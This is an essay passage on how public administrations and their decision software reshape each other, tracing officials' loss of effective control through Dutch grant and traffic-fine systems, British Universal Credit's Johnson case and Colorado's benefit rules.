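# How public administrations and their software reshape each other, and how officials lose control before machines are autonomous

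## What does it mean for officials to control a decision?

Public administration is the part of government that applies general laws to particular people. Tax offices work out what a household owes, benefit agencies decide who gets money and how much, and immigration services grant or refuse visas. Since the 1960s these bodies have handed more and more of that work to software, and they have changed their staffing, procedures and sometimes laws to suit it. Government offices used machines long before that. *Bureaucracy*, an essay by Raso and Adelmant on how states use data, describes a calculating device meant to speed up the tabulation of the 1890 United States census. That device only counted, whereas software now takes part in decisions about individuals. When an official, a database and a program have each contributed to a result, it is often unclear who controlled it.

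### Officials, files and discretion

Most accounts of the modern office start from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints his list of its features. Laws or regulations fix what each office is responsible for. Higher offices supervise lower ones, so a citizen can appeal from a lower office to a higher one through a regulated procedure. Staff keep and work from written files, and they follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An office with the power to regulate a matter sets general rules for everyone instead of issuing a separate command about each person. Weber called this model an "ideal type", which *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains is a deliberately one-sided construct against which to compare real offices. He did not intend it as a description of any actual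 administration or as a recommendation.

Weber doubted that control worked as it does in the pure model, where the rule guides the official, the file lets a superior see what the official did, and the superior can reverse it. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), he wrote, "The question is always who controls the existing bureaucratic machinery," and he thought that people without specialist training could control it only to a very limited degree. In the long run, the permanent official usually gets his way against the Cabinet minister who is nominally his superior, because the official has the technical training and the facts and documents that come with years in the job.

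Weber's minister has *formal control*, the legal authority to make, change or stop a decision. The official has more of the *effective control*, the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and stop the system that produces it. This gap existed before computers, so anyone who blames software for it has to show that software widened it.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) found a similar gap at the bottom of the hierarchy. He studied schools, police forces, welfare departments and lower courts, where staff deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards report inmates for "silent insolence", a judgement based on a facial expression. Legislators and senior administrators still set benefit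 levels and eligibility categories, but Lipsky argued that the individual decisions of front-line staff add up to the policy that people experience. Chang and Brewer (2022) draw a contrast close to the one between formal and effective control, writing that higher officials may hold more formal authority but street-level staff are more likely to affect citizens' lives.

Large caseloads push these workers into processing people in bulk, and Lipsky thought that at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. The fair baseline for judging software is therefore caseworkers with these flaws. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky gave too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion themselves and whose choices shape how much the front line has left. The objection matters more once software arrives, because managers usually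 have more say than caseworkers over what an agency buys.

Lipsky listed further automation among the choices open to governments short of money, but he did not believe that society was ready to leave discretionary decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". The word "programmed" already had a technical sense in the study of organisations. The American social scientist Herbert Simon had divided decisions into programmed and non-programmed ones in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). A programmed decision recurs often enough for the organisation to have worked out a definite procedure for it. A non-programmed decision is new or poorly structured, and someone has to think it through.

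A programmed decision in Simon's sense needs no computer. *The Impact of Computers on Management* gives the example of a large manufacturer's payroll before computers. The task recurred regularly and was too big for one person, so over time the firm turned it into a program that clerks carried out, with specified steps, a fixed order and people assigned to each step. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) described automation spreading through repetitive clerical work of this kind, and predicted that the choice between person and computer would come to depend less on technical feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

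German administrative law draws a line close to Simon's. According to *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021), a German authority may fully automate a decision only if a law provides for it and the decision involves no discretion, either in interpreting the conditions or in choosing the outcome. But a single case often contains both sorts of decision. A benefit claim, for example, can require adding up the claimant's wages, which is programmed, and working out whether two people who share a flat live together as a couple, which usually is not.

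### One claim, five points of control

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, shows where these decisions fall. In Raso and Adelmant's account, a claimant enters her details and verifies her identity online. Her account then opens with a to-do list that includes booking an interview, where she first meets an official. After that, she and the agency communicate through an online journal. Some messages come from her caseworker, some from staff in service centres around the country, and many are automated. Each month the software calculates her payment from the wages her employer has reported to the tax office. If she thinks the amount is wrong, she normally asks the department to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

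A person can exercise power over this claim at five points.

1. Setting the rule. Parliament and ministers decide who qualifies and for how much, which gives them formal control. For effective control they also need some way of making sure that the calculation in the software matches what they decided.
2. Establishing the facts. A caseworker may have the authority to assess a claimant's circumstances, while the wage figure comes from somewhere else. An employer who sends wrong or incomplete data can cause the agency to suspend a payment. Caseworkers keep some power here too, because the software's result also depends on how they describe the claimant when they enter her data.
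3. Deciding the case. Somebody, or some program, has to apply the rule to the facts. An official whose name stands on the decision has formal control of it. The control is effective only if the official has the time, the information and the system permissions to reach a different result.
4. Seeing how the result arose. Without this an official cannot tell a correct payment from an incorrect one, and a claimant cannot argue. Raso and Adelmant describe people whom a government system has flagged as debtors or as likely to overstay a visa, and who must prove the opposite, often without enough information about why the system flagged them.
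5. Changing or stopping the system. A fault in the calculation can affect every similar claim, so someone must be able to correct the software itself or switch it off, and to go on paying people in the meantime.

The appeal shows why the last point needs separate treatment. A tribunal can overturn the decision in one claimant's case, and that may be enough for her. But until somebody changes the software, it will keep making the same error for claimants who did not appeal.

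### Four kinds of software

The kind of software matters, because each tends to weaken an official's hold at a different point.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Norway pays child benefit this way. Software finds the eligible families in government databases and sends the money without parents having to do anything. For most families this is surely better than filling in a form. But no front-line official decides the case or even sees it, so discretion lies mainly with the people who design the software. Scholars call this arrangement a system-level bureaucracy. Mitrou and colleagues note that predefined rules always give the same output for the same input, but that details of a case the rules do not mention cannot affect the result.

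A risk score estimates, usually from past cases, how likely a person or case is to have some feature, such as fraud. Canada sorts tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens by risk. A tool automatically approves those with low-risk characteristics, and officers review only the ones it flags. The officers still decide those files, but each one reaches them already marked as suspect, and they have no occasion to notice a mistaken approval. Criteria drawn from past cases also carry old biases forward and become outdated when the law changes. Mitrou and colleagues cite a pilot in which a public body tried to use AI to estimate the future income of people applying for housing benefit, but gave up because the legislation changed too often.

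A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) gives the example of a system that compares two documents and highlights the points in dispute. In a benefit appeal, the documents might be the claimant's letter and the agency's original decision. An official can check the result by reading both documents, but one with forty appeals waiting may read only the highlighted points, in which case the model has in effect established the facts.

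An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other programs as it goes. Schmitz and Bryson describe such systems as able to get other digital services to act without a person in between. An agency might instruct an agent to handle reported changes of rent. For each report, the agent would open the file, look up the tenancy, recalculate the benefit and send the claimant a letter. A person gave the instruction and every step carries it out, but the payment has changed and the letter has gone out by the time an official looks at the case.

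Officials can lose effective control without *full machine agency*, the condition in which software sets and pursues its own course of action without human direction. The Norwegian system has no aims, yet it leaves the caseworker with nothing to decide. Officials may not see the case, may see it too late, or may lack the permissions to alter a field on the screen. Some trust the output too much and follow it even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, a habit researchers call automation bias. In all of these situations, the official's legal authority can remain unchanged.

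Schmitz and Bryson think that much of the worry about opaque software is misplaced. Nobody fully understands how a colleague's mind works either, so organisations check what the colleague produces. In their view, officials can likewise test whether software does its job without understanding its internal workings, and where responsibility disappears, somebody designed the system or the institution badly. This seems right for software that compares two documents, but it is harder to apply to a risk score. Nobody can tell from a visa application whether the applicant would overstay, and once an officer refuses the visa, nobody will ever find out. Schmitz and Bryson themselves say that agencies do not get the capacity for oversight by default, and that they have to specify it when they buy a system and then verify that it works.

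Their paper also explains why responsibility cannot pass to the software. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Those consequences have to matter to whoever bears them. An official cares about keeping a job or winning a promotion, but an operator can quickly reset a program or delete its memory of a penalty. So the duty has to rest with people and institutions, including those who no longer have effective control over the result.

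### The claim and how to test it

Agencies change as they adopt software. Once Universal Credit runs on employers' wage reports, the agency needs fewer people who can take paper claims, and the next version of the software can rely on those reports. This is *co-evolution*, in which software changes the organisation and the changed organisation shapes the next software. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term more widely, to machines, bureaucracies and markets that exchange data and pose similar problems of control.

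The claim examined here is that through this process officials lose effective control over decisions while keeping formal control, and that this happens well before any machine is autonomous. A stronger version is that large organisations of people and machines are already outside human control altogether. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance (2025)* takes a milder view, arguing that AI redistributes discretion among institutions, professions and citizens, and that discretion and accountability can in many cases grow together. If designers and managers have gained the control that caseworkers lost, then it has moved to other people rather than disappeared.

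The best evidence against the claim would be officials who regularly find and correct the software's errors before a court or a newspaper does. The same paper suggests looking at the workflow data that record approvals and overrides. An official overrides the software by departing from the result it gives or recommends. These data are useful, but the number of overrides alone can mislead. If software gets 50 claims in every 1,000 wrong and officials override exactly those 50, their control over individual cases could hardly be better. If only 5 of their 50 overrides hit a wrong result, they missed 45 errors and may have added 45 of their own. The override rate is 5 percent in both cases, so a researcher also needs to know which results were wrong.

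Correcting individual cases well does not settle the fifth point. An agency has effective control on that point if its staff can get a faulty rule changed within a reasonable time, or can switch the system off and still pay people that month. In every case, the comparison is with the overloaded offices that Lipsky described, where a mistake might stay in a paper file for years.

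## How do software and an administration reshape each other?

Much of the research on this question starts from Bovens and Zouridis's article *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They followed Dutch student grants and traffic fines from the time when officials judged each case to the time when computers handled nearly all of them. The first of the three stages they describe is the street-level bureaucracy that Lipsky studied. In the second, the screen-level bureaucracy, staff enter data and accept or reject what the computer proposes. In the third, the system-level bureaucracy, an official opens a file only when a citizen complains or objects.

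### Student grants

In the early twentieth century the Netherlands set up scholarships for gifted young people without money. Officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether a student was gifted enough and the family poor enough, and they had enormous leeway on both. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. Most of the staff knew their applicants, because the group changed little from year to year. They sometimes telephoned a student to ask how things were going, or contacted the dean about the student's progress.

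This also led to unfair decisions. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The main check was that a superior had to sign each decision.

The department mechanised its administration in the mid-1960s. The first computers stored information about students and printed the decisions that officials had made. Over the next fifteen years or so, computers took over more of the work, while the grant system expanded and brought in more applicants. By the early 1980s, an official could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they pressed a button. Officials' formal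 control thus already exceeded their effective control, even though the software only applied rules that people had written.

The law followed in 1986, when a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail. The ministry's student finance directorate became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank, which employed form processors instead of officials who allocated grants. The form processors typed in what students had written, and the computer then made the decision and printed it. The agency kept a few officials, who assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

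By about 1996 students were complaining in large numbers, staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work, and separate computer systems held records on the same people. The agency reorganised again. Students began to enter their own data by floppy disk, modem and internet, and the agency planned to draw income data from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities. As there was less to type in, the form-processing jobs gradually disappeared too. The remaining staff built and maintained the systems, managed production, or dealt with questions and objections.

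### Traffic fines

Until 1990 a speeding driver in the Netherlands faced criminal law, and several officials could let him off. A police officer stopped the car and decided, partly on the impression the driver made, whether to give a warning or write a ticket. The ticket was legally an offer to avoid prosecution by paying. If the driver did not pay, the public prosecutor reviewed the case afresh and could ask for more or less money or drop the case. After that it went to a judge, who nearly always imposed a fine. If the driver ignored that fine too, usually not much happened.

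Computers arrived in the late 1970s, but for about ten years they changed the decision little. The police and prosecutors put their records on computer, but they could still ask whether the driver had a reason to speed or had put anyone in danger. Then, in 1990, the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and, at the same time, introduced a large information system that covered all the bodies involved.

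From then on a camera usually recorded the offence. Police clerks entered the data, and a new body, the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), issued the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast cost a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. No official considered the case unless the driver appealed to the prosecutor, which few did. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. At first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want drivers to contact it.

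Software and law changed in a different order in the two cases. Software had removed the grant officer's discretion before the 1986 Act confirmed the change, whereas prosecutors and judges kept most of theirs through a decade of computers and lost it when the law changed. Computers made mass fining by camera practical, but they alone do not explain why individual judgement was lost. A legislature that wanted someone to consider each driver's circumstances could presumably have kept that practice, though it would have taken considerable police and court time.

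### The standardisation loop

Bovens and Zouridis explain the slower path, which student grants took, by the effect of automating a single step of a process. The organisation then has to standardise the steps that come before it.

When a student grants department prints its decision letters by computer, it uses a template, and the template needs categories, such as "full grant", "partial grant" and "refused because of parents' income". Officials who used to write whatever fitted the student now have to choose a category. The department can then write down how to arrive at each category, and more cases go through the same assessment. Because a standard assessment uses a fixed set of facts, the department knows in advance what to ask and can put the questions on a form. A change to the letter at the end of the process has thus changed the questions at the beginning. Officials now have little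 reason to telephone the student, since the form has no box for what he might say.

Changes in the law and the organisation complete the loop. Legislators can write detailed rules more easily for standard cases than for unusual ones, and programmers can turn detailed rules into software. Managers who have paid for a large system want to spread the cost over as many cases as possible, which favours one central agency over many local offices. A central agency with detailed rules and uniform work can then easily automate the next step. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the later stage, in which the rules correspond as far as possible with the algorithms in the systems, and the government adapts the law to fit them where necessary.

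This kind of agency can emerge without anyone planning it. Bovens and Zouridis found that ministers and politicians approved changes to the rules and investments in computers without ever openly debating whether they wanted such an agency. They exercised formal control many times, but each decision could pass for a technical one.

The grants case does not show how much of the standardisation came from the computer and how much from growth. A department with many more applicants would have had to standardise its work even without a computer, as the manufacturer in the earlier payroll example did with clerks alone. The loop is still a good explanation of why standardisation went so far and reached parts of the job that no one had set out to automate, such as the conversation with the student.

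The table sets out the main differences that Bovens and Zouridis draw between their three types.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases and move them along | Carry out and control the work, and communicate with citizens |
| Officials' part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None in routine cases |
| Key people | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
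| Boundaries with other organisations | Strict | Strict | Fluid |
| The law | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for those who carry it out |

Some discretion remains even in the last column. Designers have to decide what a vague term in the law means before they can program it, and their decision applies to every applicant.

Whether citizens are better off in the last column depends on what they valued in the first. Software cannot be swayed by an opinion about sewing or by the sight of who has come by car, but it also cannot ring a dean. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles on officials' discretion and computers from 1998 to January 2017, suggests a similar trade-off, in which computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service but weaken professional and relational ones.

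### Where the loop takes hold

Some laws suit this process much better than others. Bovens and Zouridis point to laws with an if/then structure, which programmers can readily translate into decision trees. Lokin (2026) gives an example in *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, her inaugural lecture as professor of lawmaking in the digital state. If a benefit is only for adults, the software compares the claimant's date of birth with the date of the application. A goal-oriented law is far harder to program, because it only lists the interests that an official has to weigh. Legal culture also matters, because countries that prize legal certainty and equal treatment tend to spell out criteria and exceptions in detail, which leaves less for programmers to work out.

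The organisation also needs a great many similar cases. It helps if one central body handles them, since small independent offices would be under much less pressure to build a shared system. Even a large agency will not change by itself. Bovens and Zouridis think it takes a dominant coalition of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. This counts against seeing the loop as inevitable, since people with something to gain have to drive it.

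An agency that automates only part of a decision may do worse than one that automates all of it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because staff then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest on this evidence that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of their three types for the rule of law. Leaving officials a small role in automated decisions may therefore not keep them in control.

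By 2026 the Netherlands was no longer debating whether to automate the execution of its laws. Lokin says that legal rules are so dense and cover so many people that carrying them out by hand is impossible. She returns to a question from Zouridis's 2000 doctoral thesis, the source of both Dutch cases, about whether legislation still steers the administration or has become a product of the organisation and its computers. Lokin thinks the question is more pressing now because law, organisation and technology have become inseparable.

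Part of her concern is timing. Dutch lawmaking has essentially not changed since the constitution of 1848, and lawmakers still consider execution only after settling the policy and the legislation. Agencies, meanwhile, build software in short cycles and revise it as they go. Zouridis and colleagues describe a small group of developers at the CJIB who regularly propose small applications and improvements. Management decides which to adopt, so the developers have no formal authority, but in practice they steer much of the development. A parliament has little chance of noticing a long series of small changes, each of which a manager has properly approved, whereas it could have noticed a reorganisation like the one of 1986.

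### When agencies feed one another

In the 2002 account, an agency mainly reshaped itself, but when Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject, they described agencies reshaping one another. They drew on two Dutch operations that van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016, child benefit and income assessment.

When a child is born in the Netherlands, the parents register the birth with the municipality. The data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit and prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 a computer decided 77 percent of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged the case as possible fraud or because the case involved something foreign, such as a birth abroad, and the database lacked enough information. The computer then adjusts the benefit as the child grows older, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they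 ask for it. The result also goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

Income data is handled in much the same way, on a larger scale. Employers' payroll software calculates and withholds wage tax, and the figures reach the tax authorities through a social security agency. The tax authorities fill in the return, and the citizen checks and signs it. Computers decided some 90 percent of the 11 million returns submitted each year, leaving about 1.1 million for officials. For an estimated 3.5 million people who paid wage tax but did not have to file a return, the income figure went straight into a national database. Other agencies use the official income figures to decide who qualifies for means-tested schemes.

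These shares describe the middle of the last decade, and they measure only who or what made each decision, not whether it was right. They may also overstate how much officials still control, because fraud-risk rules in the software select which returns an official sees, much as a tool does with Canadian visa applications.

When agencies link their systems, this mutual reshaping extends beyond any single agency. For one agency to use another's data, both must mean the same thing by words such as "income", so the government harmonises definitions across different laws. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies sometimes reuse data before this happens, when the definitions match only approximately. Receiving agencies mostly do not check the substance of the data and rely on citizens to report mistakes.

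Lokin gives the example of a tenant whose housing benefit is set at nil because somebody else is registered at his address. He did not know, because nobody informs the main occupant of a new registration. Only his municipality can remove the other person from the population register; the benefits office and the ministry that manages the register cannot. The municipality hesitates because it is hard to prove that a person does not live somewhere. Even if the tenant gets the registration removed, the register does not apply the correction retroactively, so the old decision stands. Lokin notes that the law lets agencies depart from the register, but that they often stick to it strictly.

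In terms of the five points of control, the benefits office keeps its authority over the decision but has largely given up control over the facts. The municipality controls the fact at issue but has no say over the benefit. The power to correct the case has been split between offices rather than, strictly speaking, lost to a machine, and no office holds all of it. Errors are also technically difficult to fix. In the systems that van Eck studied, a decision might be stored as a two-digit code. If the agency later withdrew the decision, it could not delete the code and could only add a note that the code was wrong.

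The employers' part in the tax chain shows that this reshaping extends beyond government. In a CSET paper, Richard Danzig treats machines, bureaucracies and markets as systems that people invented to process more information than one mind can hold. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs: bits for a machine, prices for a market, entries on a form for a bureaucracy. Bureaucracies typically get their information by requiring it, markets by giving people incentives to provide it, and machines by gathering whatever data they can find or by simulating it. Because each needs what the others collect, a change in one alters the others. For example, the Dutch tax authority requires wage data, firms buy software that can supply them, and the authority then designs its own process around what that software delivers.

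Danzig also notes that bureaucrats resist sharing information because controlling it gives them power, which works against the loop. He quotes a national commission that found data in the United States Department of Defense to be "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded". Dutch agencies evidently overcame much of that reluctance, with help from laws that made sharing possible. Danzig argues more broadly that the most immediate worries about intelligent machines are worries about how bureaucracies and markets will use them. That fits the Dutch record well, but it is an analogy between very broad categories and gives little help in working out which official lost control of which decision. The Dutch cases are more useful for that.

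### Has discretion gone or only become harder to see?

Some researchers doubt that front-line discretion disappeared. According to Zouridis and colleagues, Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) used two Dutch cases to argue that staff in system-level bureaucracies still have room to interpret and choose. They argue that the computer has hidden this discretion rather than moved it to the designers.

The concealment arises because software changes how the parts of an organisation communicate. Before its introduction, a legal adviser might discuss a doubtful case with the caseworker, and a manager might hear about it in person. Afterwards, they communicate through work instructions, reports and management information systems. The caseworker still interprets the applicant's situation when entering it, but the report managers receive contains only the categories. Jorna and Wagenaar thought losing these personal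 ties could even cause an organisation to disintegrate.

If they are right, it is the manager who has lost control of the decision, because a caseworker who knows which entry will produce which result can still steer the outcome. Zouridis and colleagues accept part of this, saying that officials in complex areas of law can still shape what they feed into the system. But caseworkers cannot hide discretion when nobody in the agency enters the data, as when students enter their own or an employer's payroll program supplies income figures. Concealment therefore seems to describe the screen-level stage and difficult cases well, but it describes the 90 percent of tax returns that no official handled much less well.

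A study of British local authorities raises a different doubt, about who does the designing. For *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (2020), Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues used documents, a survey, interviews and two case studies. They looked at predictive tools and at what they call autonomous agents, a term that in 2020 covered programs capable of some independent action, including ones that help citizens with service requests. Adoption was at an early stage. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the change there is "not just a shift from street-level to system-level discretion".

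Where power does move towards the system, they argue, people with different kinds of knowledge help design and introduce it, so power does not simply pass to programmers. Front-line staff use other tools themselves, and these change what information reaches them. They call this mixture algorithmic bureaucracy, in which officials and algorithms become entangled in the same work.

The British findings qualify the Dutch model more than they refute it. A British local authority delivers many different services, often to small numbers of people, and is one of several hundred separate bodies. It lacks the volume and centralisation that Bovens and Zouridis named as conditions, so their theory would not predict that it reaches the third stage quickly. The findings do undercut the idea that discretion must pass to a separate class of designers. An authority can involve its own staff in the design,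 and Vogl and colleagues advise doing so because outsiders may not know the local difficulties.

### Police officers and social workers

Bovens and Zouridis originally limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework. They left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. The 2020 chapter likewise makes no claims about the police, social work, schools or courts, although it says that some of the same trends are visible there.

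The caution is reasonable because police officers and social workers collect many of the important facts in person, and much of the law that guides them sets aims for them to weigh. The loop depends on an earlier step that the organisation can standardise, and conversations in people's homes are hard to standardise.

Inspectors are a useful test because they apply detailed law but do it on the spot. Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn (2004), cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that information technology curtailed inspectors' leeway, but that inspectors protected their discretion by acting strategically. Software has changed a good deal since 2004, so this is weak evidence about inspectors today.

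Courts and tax offices may also differ in how they respond internally to digitisation. *Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices* compares a Norwegian district court with a Norwegian tax office. Earlier studies were inconclusive, finding that computers both enabled and constrained discretion. The paper looks for an explanation in the conflict between the market-style goals of digitisation and professional norms.

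Social work is more exposed to automation than the limits of the Dutch theory might suggest. *Digital Discretion* studies automated decisions in Swedish social services that run on robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks in other programs, and finds some of the effects positive. Kersing (2026) is much more critical. Her qualitative research on welfare in Rotterdam, in the area of work and income, found that data-driven technology obscured accountability and made encounters with the welfare service impersonal and often alienating. Qualitative research can show how officials and claimants experience a system, but not how many decisions it changed. Work and income is also the part of municipal welfare that most resembles a benefit agency, with eligibility conditions to check and sums to pay, so one would expect the loop to reach it early. Her findings would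 apply less readily to areas such as child protection.

Zouridis and colleagues observe that police professionals still do street-level work, while algorithms determine where the force sends its officers. An officer sent to a corner by a computer's forecast can still decide there whether to warn someone or make an arrest. But the line between police work and case processing can move. Until 1990, handling speeding in the Netherlands was ordinary police work, with a patrol car, a roadside conversation and an officer's impression of the driver. It became suitable for a decision factory after the law made the driver's reasons irrelevant and a camera could record the only facts that still mattered.

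## Who decides what the law says once it is code?

A computer that issues speeding fines needs little more than the driver's speed, the limit and a table of fines. Most laws are harder to turn into code. Someone has to translate each phrase into a condition that software can test, and that person often settles questions the legislature left open.

### From statute to software

Claimants with jobs lose part of their Universal Credit as they earn more, so the software that calculates the benefit needs a definition of earnings. The regulations, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), count statutory sick pay as earnings but exclude some expenses and pension contributions. Ministers made those choices, but if the regulations do not cover a type of payment, whoever writes the software has to decide whether to count it.

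Vague terms are harder to program. Florida limits how long a family can receive cash assistance but extends the limit in cases of "hardship". *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, describes how staff interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether her situation counted as hardship and entered their decision. The state could have programmed a test instead, such as a maximum income, but that would have fixed one reading of "hardship" for every family.

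The next task is to match the legal terms to data that the agency can get. Universal Credit already receives employers' wage reports, and for most employees it counts a wage in the month when the report arrives. This saves the considerable effort of working out which weeks of work a payment was for, but it makes the date of a payment matter as well as its size.

The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose a claimant earns £1,000, can earn £300 without losing any benefit, and loses benefit equal to 63 percent of the rest. Subtracting the £300 first leaves £700, so the claimant loses £441. Taking 63 percent of the whole wage first and then subtracting the £300 would reduce the loss to £330. The Universal Credit regulations fix the order, but a less detailed rule might leave it to the programmer.

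Software also needs defaults for missing information. If no wage report arrives, Universal Credit treats the claimant's wages as zero unless the department suspects a reporting failure. A form's design can set defaults too. In 2005 Florida's online application had no option for a relative who wanted to claim on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Citron points out that caseworkers could not overrule this, because the online system was the only way to apply.

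Finally, someone decides which cases an official will see. Citron gives the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A doctor may bill for twelve services when state policy normally covers ten. Some systems pay for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two. An official looks at the case only if the doctor asks for a review, so in practice the legal exception depends on how persistent the doctor is.

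American agencies usually have to invite public comment before they adopt a general rule. Citron argues that programmers who change a rule while coding it are in effect making a new one, without the authority to do so and without giving the public a chance to comment. Programmers can also influence policy before a rule exists. She cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

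### Two wages in one month

Danielle Johnson worked in a school kitchen in England and claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017. The benefit uses monthly assessment periods that start from the date of the claim, so each of hers ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her school paid her on the last working day of the month. Whenever the last day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wage came early, so one period contained two wages and the next had none.

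The table shows the effect on the same invented claimant as before. She earns £1,000, and her benefit falls by 63 percent of her earnings above a £300 allowance. The table assumes that her full benefit is at least as large as the deductions.

| | Wages counted | Wages above the allowance | Deduction from benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paydays, first month | £1,000 | £700 | £441 |
| Normal paydays, second month | £1,000 | £700 | £441 |
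| **Total** | £2,000 | £1,400 | **£882** |
| Early payday, first month | £2,000 | £1,700 | £1,071 |
| Early payday, second month | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| **Total** | £2,000 | £1,700 | **£1,071** |

She has earned the same amount but receives £189 less, which is 63 percent of the £300 allowance she could not use in the second month. The allowance does not carry over, so she never gets the money back.

The real allowance for claimants like Johnson was £192 in 2018. According to the judgment, someone with her dates and a payday on the last day of the month missed it four times that year. She would have lost about £484 in benefit, close to the £500 a year that Johnson mentioned. By 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, so missing it four times would have cost about £736. Meers's commentary on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, gives the loss as £1,168, but that is the sum of the four allowances,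 not the benefit lost.

Johnson brought the case with three other single mothers, and the monthly swings were themselves a problem for all four. Katie Stewart's monthly award varied between £219 and £1,418. Claire Woods wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the National Health Service. The health service pays on the last working day of the month, so she became a secretary at a livestock auction instead. She had tried closing her claim and starting a new one, but the rules gave her the same dates. Possibly 85,000 claimants were affected.

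The barrister for the Department for Work and Pensions accepted that the effect was arbitrary, but argued that an automated system needs simple and clearly defined inputs. By September 2018 the computer system had cost £1.3 billion. One official said that enabling the software to alter assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another also spoke of rebuilding the calculator from scratch, but put the lowest cost at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. The officials may have had different changes in mind, but estimates so far apart are weak evidence that a narrow fix was unaffordable. The department estimated that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. At that rate, doing so once for each of 85,000 people would take about 127,500 hours.

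The judges disagreed about what the regulation meant. It bases earnings on "the actual amounts received" in a period. A lower court had held in 2019 that "based on" left room to adjust for an early payday. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading, partly because the regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation without an official's judgement. The plan to automate helped determine what the regulation meant in law. On the Court of Appeal's reading, the software had applied the regulation correctly, and the fault lay in the regulation.

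The claimants won on a different ground. The court held that refusing to make an exception for this problem was irrational, because no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way. Lady Justice Rose noted that anyone can predict weekends and bank holidays years ahead. She could not accept that programmers were unable to make the software detect two similar wages in one period and move the second to the next. The department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the ruling depended on unusual facts and did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit in general.

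The court also looked for evidence that somebody had chosen this outcome, but found nothing in the papers from 2011 and 2012 to show that officials had pointed out the problem to the minister. He had at one stage wanted to let claimants with monthly wages align their assessment periods with their paydays, but the department dropped the idea after further work. Officials had also told him that designers were working on thresholds that would prompt an investigation when earnings changed sharply, but the final scheme did not include them. The minister had formal control over the design, yet the features that might have caught the problem were left out during development.

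The department did not appeal. New regulations, laid on 20 October 2020, let it move a wage to a different assessment period, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. They came two and a half years after Johnson and Woods started their cases. That December, a member of parliament asked whether claimants would get back the money they had already lost. The minister's reply, in StreetGuide's copy of the *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020), described what would happen in future cases.

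Ministers kept the power to amend the regulation at any time, but they used it only after a court had ruled against them. The caseworkers who dealt with the four women could do very little, because the wage reports were accurate and the calculation followed the rules.

### Colorado's wrong rules

In Colorado, by contrast, the rules in the software often did not match the law. In September 2004 the state launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled Medicaid, cash welfare and food stamps. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Citron counts more than 900 incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007, citing the state's notes on corrections to the tables.

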